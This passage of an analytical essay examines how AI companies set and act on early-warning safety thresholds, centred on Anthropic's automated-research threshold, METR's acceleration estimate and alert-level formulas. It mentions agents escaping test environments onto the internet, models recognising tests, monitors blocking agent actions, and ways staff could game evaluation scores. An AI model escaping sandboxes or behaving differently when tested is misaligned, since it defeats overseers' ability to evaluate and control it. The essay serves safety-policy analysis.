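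However, OpenAI never had to stop selling anything. The incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The pauses delayed future income, which probably hurts less than losing current income. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a direct loss of sales. But if GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November, was its replacement, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model, and OpenAI lost much less than it would have by cancelling a product for good.

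Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, by more than a month to better protect its models and trade secrets from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. The warning shows that Anthropic's managers regarded pauses as a commercial risk and still went ahead with one. It doesn't show how much money the delay lost, because companies list every risk they can think of in these filings. Preventing theft also protects Anthropic's own property, so the delay is weaker evidence of its willingness to spend money on other people's safety.

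OpenAI's decision to postpone its share listing is even harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune on 12 September that "given everything happening with safety", this would be a bad moment to go public, and that the company didn't feel pressure to do so (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). OpenAI gave up, for now, a chance to raise money and make it easier for employees to sell their shares, but a company under investigation might have had to accept a lower price. Staying private could help safety if it spares managers from having to justify every delay to new shareholders. Barmann expected Anthropic to postpone its listing too, but Anthropic went ahead with its filing.

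### Who gains from a joint slowdown?

In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter therefore partly reflects OpenAI's own position, though the employees who signed it may still have been sincere.

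Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

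A sceptic can point out that a joint slowdown suits the companies in front. Suppose one developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops alone for six months, its lead shrinks to three months. If both stop, its lead stays at nine, and smaller companies may find it harder to catch up if the rules are expensive to follow. The leader would prefer a joint pause whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted to protect its position, so we can infer very little about its motives from its support for one.

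The companies' interests may also match the public's. If racing leaves the firms themselves worse off, as it can in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an agreement to slow down could both raise profits and reduce the danger. A slowdown could therefore be good policy even if calling for one helps the companies commercially. The details would matter more than the motive, especially whether the rules restrict the leading developers at least as much as their competitors.

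Some of the people asking for a slowdown also criticised the companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers told NPR the leading companies were too focused on racing. A campaign meant only to protect the companies' profits would be unlikely to include such complaints. Many researchers disagree with the warnings altogether and think that talk of a threat to humanity distracts from more concrete problems such as cybersecurity.

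Slowing down alone is better evidence of a company's motives than supporting a joint slowdown, because its competitors gain while it waits. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down alone in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. Their support for a joint slowdown in September committed them to much less, because the governments they most needed, those of the United States and China, seemed unlikely to agree soon. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the chief executives of fear-mongering.

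## Did Anthropic act when it came close to its own early-warning line?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly slowed down in 2026 after something had gone wrong. An early-warning threshold is supposed to make a company act before that happens. Anthropic had set one at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's own research progress. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next one even faster. With each round, people have less time to check a new model before it starts working on its successor. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was very close to this threshold.

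### Where Anthropic drew the line

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's policy has two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model did not seem close to this.

The other concerns the pace of progress across all its models. Anthropic meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" the pace to double, which means making "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace. It compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to bring further acceleration.

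Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes ten months, five of them spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to finish. If AI doubles the speed of the coding, the project still takes seven and a half months, so progress is only a third faster.

The wording of the threshold has changed over time. In March 2025, the policy already set it at two years' progress in one, but Anthropic measured this against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an "updated threshold" for automated research, so the company changed it again after its previous report in February. The August report was still the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page when Zinner checked it in November, so the current wording was probably in force in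 August too.

Zinner's list of steps for a company at the threshold does not include a pause. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. Its established bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders for finding flaws, and it aims to make its own testers better at getting past its safeguards than all those outsiders combined. Anthropic would describe its progress in reports that outsiders can review. As elsewhere in the policy, it recommends stricter steps for the whole industry without promising to take them alone.

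### What the public and private reports contained

Anthropic published its 186-page Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast.

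METR, which also saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. By its calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner and Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. At that pace, a year of work achieves what used to take 11 days less than two years. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the factor had been 1.2, so its readers couldn't have known that Anthropic was within 2% of its own threshold.

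METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold lies below the dangerous level. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

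### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and some of the company's forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

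They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One of their main pieces of evidence was that an index combining models' scores on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If that interval is treated as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two.

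METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. This share matters because the policy requires comparing actual progress with progress without much help from AI. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. The actual pace is only about 1.6 times as fast as that. So Anthropic could have nearly doubled its old pace even though AI had not come close to doubling what the company would otherwise achieve.

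In informal polls, staff using the best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even a true twelvefold gain might not double the pace of research. In the ten-month project above, it would cut the five months of coding to less than two weeks but leave the five months of waiting, so progress would be about 1.85 times as fast.

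Other researchers couldn't have seen the full acceleration from Anthropic's released models alone. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had trained but not released. People who see only released models will therefore notice an acceleration later than the company does and have less time to prepare.

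The index may exaggerate the speed-up, because its tasks are easy to mark and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Rodriguez also describes a more specific objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump would reduce the factor to about 1.4, well below the threshold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the index was only the part it was allowed to publish.

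Ord's objection still weakens the public case, and Shlegeris's reply relies on evidence readers can't see. But METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and almost every version gave a factor of around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said the exercise convinced him. The speed-up does look smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies instead of with its own past. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

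The true factor could also be higher than METR's estimate if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

### What Anthropic removed

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when important evidence was missing. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles and most of the reasoning behind the 80% share. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

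Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could increase the danger by giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

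The second reason is plausible, since a description of how Anthropic sped up its research could help less careful companies do the same. Anthropic also removed nothing from another outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it could have vetoed or cut it. But that review was much lighter and probably contained fewer trade secrets. Because Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour secrecy here, we can't tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

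McCandlish's argument justifies hiding methods better than hiding results. A rival that learns Anthropic is moving 1.97 times as fast as before doesn't learn how to do the same. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its own estimate of the speed-up in November, so it is hard to see why the August report couldn't have included a number. Forecasts for future models are a harder case, because they might reveal what the company is building. Anthropic kept those out of METR's report as well.

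### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's next statements about the threshold came in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic says progress has sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
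| 5 November | METR says Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it had decided "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It was not relying on observations of current models, so this doesn't contradict what it had said about Mythos 5.2 the day before. Zinner's article, which reports a change between the two November filings, names a bot as co-author, but Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on Gizmodo, reports the same change.

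Anthropic declared its threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for a decisive signal. DuPont, by contrast, stopped defending CFCs only after scientists had measured ozone loss over populated regions. But Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models in its forecast or say how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic acted early or several months late.

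The filing in which Anthropic announced the crossing also set the price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The timing reveals little about the company's motives. Companies have to tell investors about important developments before selling them shares, so a legal duty could explain the announcement. Investors might also have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan. A company that wanted a high share price could therefore have had reasons both to announce the crossing and to play it down.

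### Why did Anthropic place itself below the line in August?

Anthropic may have been unsure. Most of METR's researchers also leaned towards thinking that it hadn't crossed the threshold by July, and METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an independent AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These people had no financial interest in the answer, yet they made the same mistake as Anthropic, or a larger one. Uncertainty explains well why Anthropic didn't declare the threshold met, but not why the public report left out how close the company was.

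A more critical explanation is that Anthropic chose the most reassuring description its figures allowed. It had also erred toward reassurance in February, when it argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed a small number of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. METR repeated its main criticism in an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

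Two reports are too few to establish a habit, and some of Anthropic's conduct suggests that it wasn't trying to make everything look safe. The company gave METR the private version, which contained the embarrassing figures. In the public version, it raised its rating of the risk that models will act against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that it had missed for 11 months.

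The threshold may also be a poor measure, because nobody can detect a change in pace until some time after it happens. Suppose a model's score on an index normally rises by 15 points a year, the pace then doubles to 30, and each measurement can be wrong by three points. After two months, the score is only 2.5 points higher than it would have been at the old pace, which is within the margin of error. After six months the difference is 7.5 points and fairly clear, but by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from such "lagging indicators".

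Letting Anthropic act on what it expects is meant to solve this problem, but it also makes the August decision harder to defend. If progress was already 1.97 times as fast and AI was getting better at research, a doubling was reasonable to expect. In Anthropic's defense, it was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that its own models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. The conditions rely on words as loose as "plausible" and "substantial", so an honest reader of the same figures could have placed the company on either side of the line.

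The difficulty of the measure seems to best explain Anthropic's decision in August, though the company also seems to have described that decision in wording favourable to itself. An internal forecast dated that summer could change this assessment if it showed that Anthropic's researchers already expected AI to double the pace of progress. The company would then have met its own threshold in August and failed to say so.

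### The precautions that followed

In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It already had some of its planned monitoring in place. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. One system checked each action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 urgent cases a week to people. These systems cover part of what Anthropic means by "eyes on everything", which also includes monitoring human insiders.

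On 30 November the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

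These measures resemble the security and alignment work that Anthropic had planned for this threshold, and the delay goes further. But Amodei said he wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, and neither Mathur nor WPXI reports that he linked the decision to the threshold. Anthropic may have acted because it had crossed the threshold, or it may have wanted to make these changes anyway. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on how fast AI was progressing inside the company, where it stood against its policy, and what new precautions it was taking.

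If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, almost four months passed before it said so. At double the old pace, that is as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months.

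## How can a threshold trigger action before there is proof?

To act in time, a company has to allow for delays like Anthropic's when it sets an alert threshold. It also has to decide in advance how to treat a measurement that is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Where to put the alert

The company sets its alert by working down from the dangerous level. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The length of tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, and the company needs eight months to respond. That length will double twice in eight months, so the company has to start responding when its model reaches 40 hours. But its tests might show only half of what the model can do, so the company sets the alert at 20 hours.

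The alert level is D / 2^(R/T + m), where D is the dangerous level, R is the response time, T is the doubling time and m is the margin for measurement error, counted in doublings. Here that gives 160 / 2^(8/4 + 1) = 160 / 8 = 20. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Alert level |
|---|---|
| None | 20 hours |
| Task length doubles every seven months | 36 hours |
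| Task length doubles every two months | 5 hours |
| The company can respond in four months | 40 hours |
| The company tests only every four months | 10 hours |
| The true figure could be 3.4 times the measured one | About 12 hours |

Testing every four months requires a lower alert because a model might pass the level just after a test, and the company wouldn't notice for four months. The last row uses METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an estimate of 16 hours and an upper end of 55 hours. A margin of one doubling would have been too small for that measurement because it would have covered only up to 32 hours.

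A company that can respond quickly can set a higher threshold for acting, so it will raise fewer false alarms. Preparing protections early therefore makes waiting safer, which gives even a company that dislikes precautions a reason to prepare them.

An alert can also go out of date. If the company keeps the alert at 20 hours but progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the model will reach 160 hours in six months, two months before the protections are ready. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, allows the company to test more often or move its alerts if faster progress has made its safety buffer too small.

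The dangerous level itself is the hardest number to choose, since nobody knows that 160 hours is the right figure. Google DeepMind faces a similar uncertainty. According to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's tests, the existing tests imitate parts of each threat but fall well below the level that would justify radical action, and the company still needs good tests at that level. It can treat this uncertainty as another reason for a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that its margin covers the limits of its threat modelling as well as those of its tests.

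The baseline used to define the dangerous level should also stay fixed. If each new model helps a weapon-maker 20% more than the last one, no single release looks like a large step, but five releases multiply the help by about 2.5. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and ruled out other companies' models as the baseline.

### Three rules for an uncertain estimate

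METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. In that position, a company could choose to act only if the lower bound passes the threshold, or it could act if the central estimate or even just the upper bound does.

| Rule | Decision for 1.5 to 2.8 | Estimate that would trigger action | Chance of acting if the true figure is exactly 2 |
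|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the lower bound passes 2 | Wait | About 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Act if the central estimate passes 2 | Wait | 2 | 50% |
| Act unless the upper bound falls short of 2 | Act | About 1.4 | 97.5% |

The third column assumes that the interval's width stays proportional to the estimate. One rule then triggers action at an estimate of 1.4 and another at 2.5, so readers can't tell when a company with a published threshold of 2 will act unless it also says which rule it will use.

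Each rule sets a threshold for action. If we read the interval as a probability distribution, the lower-bound rule requires a 97.5% chance that the true figure has passed the line, the central rule about 50%, and the upper-bound rule 2.5%. By the C/L formula, the central rule suits a precaution that costs half as much as the loss it prevents, and the upper-bound rule suits one that costs a fortieth as much. Acting on the best estimate is therefore far too slow when a cheap step could prevent a very large loss, even though it sounds neutral.

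The comparison needs some care with an early-warning threshold, because crossing one isn't a catastrophe. A company that misses the crossing loses some of its lead time, though that loss can still be large if the protections take many months to build.

The lower-bound rule also lets a company with a poor test keep waiting, because its interval is wide, while the upper-bound rule gives it a reason to measure better. If its estimate is 1.6 and its interval is as wide as METR's, the upper bound is about 2.4 and the company must act. If a better test halves the interval's width relative to the estimate, the upper bound falls to about 1.9 and the company can carry on.

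Google DeepMind uses a version of the upper-bound rule for its most dangerous levels. If it can't rule out that a model has reached one, it treats the model as if it has and adds protections. OpenAI used the same wording about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, and says it reached that conclusion only the night before it told the public.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research mixes two standards: "expect" suggests a best estimate, while "plausible" sets a lower standard. The wording leaves unclear what to do when the estimate is 1.9 and the upper bound is 2.8.

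### How real alerts have worked

In 2023 Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the "effective compute" that would raise concern, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods hadn't improved. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

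In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one test and reach almost four times the trigger by the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. If effective compute quadrupled every six months, Anthropic would reach that level in less than two months, far too soon to build serious protections. The policy didn't need more time because it required Anthropic to stop training until the protections were ready. A company that isn't willing to pause needs a much larger buffer to allow for continued growth while it builds protections.

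Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also extended the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. Both reasons are sensible. But if abilities double every four months, a company that may notice a danger three months later than before should set its alert about 40% lower, and readers can't tell whether it has done so from a policy without a number. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026.

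Google DeepMind (2024) set out to test its models often enough to be alerted before they reached a critical level, which it defines as the point where a model without protections could contribute to severe harm. The company first used these alerts in practice in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, and it responded with protections and more frequent tests. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, later reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

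When Google DeepMind released Deep Think on 1 August 2025, it couldn't yet say whether the model had passed the critical level for such weapons. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company had already added measures to block dangerous answers, monitor for misuse and limit abusive accounts, and had tested these protections by attacking them. By November, it had concluded that the model was below the critical level. The alert had led the company to act about three months or more before it had an answer.

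Events between those dates make the case harder to judge. On 22 September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels. The definition for weapons had concerned a substantial increase in a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties, but now concerns additional expected harm on a severe scale. In November the company tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it did not reach the revised alert, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions.

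Google DeepMind says the new definition reflects real-world harm more accurately. It also had preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with an earlier Gemini model, and experts who tried to extract dangerous help got little beyond what was on the web. These are good reasons to lower an estimate of danger. But a more capable model did not set off an alert that a weaker one had, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that is due to the evidence and how much to the new definition. The company still kept its protections in place.

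The hacking alert had a different limitation. Once a model has passed it, a single alert can't show how fast models are approaching the critical level. Deep Think solved four of 12 hard hacking challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 a few months later, yet both results counted as reaching the alert but not the critical level. Google DeepMind still had some way of measuring progress toward that level, because it had by then written 13 harder challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro solved from start to finish.

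OpenAI's High and Critical levels can work as an alert and a danger line. OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking in February 2026, and by 7 August it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. A company that started preparing for Critical only when it reached High would have had about six months. With the eight-month response time in the example above, it would have finished about two months late.

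| Design | Early warning | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests meant to trigger six times below the level of concern | Pause training unless protections are ready | Nobody knew how large the buffer should be |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert below each critical level | Analyse the risk, then apply a response plan | The company can redefine the levels |
| OpenAI, 2026 | High, which lies below Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | The gap for hacking lasted only about six months |
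| Anthropic, 2026, for automated research | A doubled pace of progress | Security work, monitoring and reports | A change of pace shows up late |

### Writing the response beforehand

If a company hasn't agreed how to respond to an alert, it will have to argue about the response after the alert, when delay has become expensive. Anthropic tried to settle the response in advance in its 2023 policy. If a test triggered an alert and the next level of protection was ready, the company would switch it on and continue. If the protection wasn't ready, it would pause training and determine which of several situations applied.

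If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write a better one before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it at once, and senior managers would decide whether to delete it. If Anthropic found that a model already on sale was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check how existing customers were using it.

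In the policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to rehearse the steps involved. Under the C/L formula, such planning lowers C, the cost of acting, so a company that has done it should act on weaker evidence even if it considers only its own profits.

Later policies leave more of the response undecided. Google DeepMind may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a given level, because it can't always foresee what will be suitable. Anthropic now calls a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". That is reasonable, because a list of security controls from 2023 would already look outdated. But a company can set a minimum in advance and decide the technical details later. For example, it could require that nobody new gets access to the model until the protections have withstood an attack by outside testers. Without such a minimum, managers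 can satisfy the rule with whatever is convenient at the time.

### Graded steps and near misses

One alert that triggers every step will usually be too early for some steps or too late for others. The alert formula can be used to set a separate level for each step. The levels below are calculated with danger at 160 hours, a doubling every four months and a margin of one doubling.

| Step | Time needed | Start when the model reaches |
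|---|---|---|
| Build a secure computing cluster | Eight months | 20 hours |
| Train and test filters for dangerous requests | Four months | 40 hours |
| Limit the model to customers the company has vetted | A few days | About 80 hours |

The slowest step has to start first, even if it is expensive. The step that hurts customers most can come last because the company can take it within days. If the warning proves wrong at 40 hours, the company has paid for some security it may need later anyway, and customers have lost nothing. Very cheap steps, such as monitoring or another test, can start earlier than the formula requires.

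Testing can be graded too. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to start with a simple multiple-choice test and thoroughly evaluate only the models that did well on it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for less advanced developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, with proportionate precautions. Anthropic's February 2026 policy said that earlier thresholds with lighter measures "may be sensible" for automated research. That sentence was still in the policy in July, when METR thought the company might already have crossed the main threshold.

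The trigger can be an event instead of a test score. A company could decide to stop similar tests whenever an agent escapes a test environment, even if nobody was harmed, and to resume them only after finding the cause. If one escape in 20 harms an outsider, the first escape has a 95% chance of harming no outsiders, and the company can learn from it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have stopped its tests in May 2026, when staff first noticed that agents had found a way onto the internet.

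The company should name these events in advance, because people often feel safer after a near miss. General promises help less. Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from incidents, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to respond promptly when monitoring showed a model unexpectedly trying to act in the real world, but neither promise specifies what an on-call engineer should do.

### End dates and rule changes

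Managers may accept a precaution more readily if they know it will end. Before the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy worried less about a short delay than about a permanent temperature limit. A company can ease that worry by having a restriction expire after, say, three months unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

The end date tempts a company that wants the restriction lifted to avoid looking for evidence. One solution is to extend the restriction automatically if the company has not produced the result of an agreed test. The company then loses money by not testing. For a danger that could be irreversible, the same logic supports extending the restriction when the result is unclear.

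Google's recent releases show how short a temporary limit can be. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that in October 2026 the company first gave its new Carbon model only to selected cybersecurity firms. It had done the same with Argon, which it then opened to the public within about two weeks. A delay that short gives defenders a head start on fixing known flaws but too little time for a long study.

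Companies also need rules for revising their thresholds. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold, a week before the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed it. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April. According to the company, the July revision excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that such cases shouldn't count because the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself.

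The July revision may well have improved the definition, and Anthropic explained its reasons when it published the change. But staff who revise a threshold while their own model is close to it can guess which wording will let them continue. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision has the same problem, and so does Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

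A complete ban on changing a threshold when a model is close to it would go too far, because some thresholds turn out to be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stricter protections once a model could do half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A year later it decided that this level of ability didn't call for those protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. A ban might have forced it to spend heavily on protections it no longer thought necessary.

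A narrower rule could let a company tighten a threshold at any time but apply a looser one only to later models. It could also require the company to publish a model's results under both the old and new wording. Anthropic's 2023 response plan had a similar safeguard. The company could replace a test it considered too sensitive, but training had to stay paused in the meantime, which removed much of the advantage of changing the rule.

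### If the alarm goes off too often

An alert set far below the dangerous level will go off for many harmless models. For example, if two of 100 models are dangerous and a test flags both along with 20 harmless ones, only one alert in 11 is correct. Staff who have dealt with ten harmless alerts in a row will find it hard to take the next one seriously, and it probably will be harmless too.

The problem gets worse if a company adds a generous margin for every possible error. In the 160-hour example, each additional doubling of the margin triggers the alert four months earlier. Three more doublings would keep the company on alert for an extra year, and the alert would bring no benefit for most of that time.

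Being clear about what an alert means helps a company act before there is proof. Google DeepMind's hacking alert was meant to go off before a model reached the critical level, so it wasn't wrong merely because Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be below that level. It would be fairer to call the alert a mistake if no later model came close to the critical level in the period the alert was supposed to cover. A company could record whether one did for every alert and adjust the alert level after several results.

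Graded steps also make false alarms cheaper. Suppose a company gets alerts about ten models, only one of which is dangerous, and a full response costs $100m. Responding fully to every alert costs $1bn. If the company instead starts with a $5m step that includes a better test, and the test clears six of the nine harmless models, it spends $50m on first steps and $400m on four full responses. The total of $450m is less than half as much, and the dangerous model still gets a full response. This works only if the better test finishes early enough to leave time for the full response, so the first alert has to come sooner.

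### If the measure gets gamed

Once permission to launch depends on a score, people at the company have a reason to keep that score below the threshold. They can do this without faking anything. They might choose tests that their model does badly on, or test it without the tools that customers will give it. They might also make many small updates, each too minor to require a new evaluation.

Some defences are fairly simple. A rule can count the total change since the last full evaluation, so that small updates add up. Testers can train a model a little further and give it tools before they measure it. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model counted any ability that somebody could bring out for less than 1% of the training cost, partly because someone who stole the model could do the same. Testers can also keep the questions secret so that developers can't train the model to pass.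 Google DeepMind does this for some of its content-safety tests and gives the model's developers only broad findings.

Using several different measures makes a threshold harder to game, because a company would have to keep all of them low at once. It also causes more false alarms. If any one of three independent tests can trigger the alert and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, together they wrongly flag about 14%.

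A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to defend against. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's latest safety report, thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. Secret questions don't solve this. Records of what a model does in ordinary use are harder to game, because a model that treated all of its work as a test would have to behave well all the time. But these records come after people have started to rely on the model.

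### When nobody can prove that a model is safe

The upper-bound rule requires a company to act unless it can show that its model is below the threshold. A fair objection is that this may stop all development, because such proof may not exist. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

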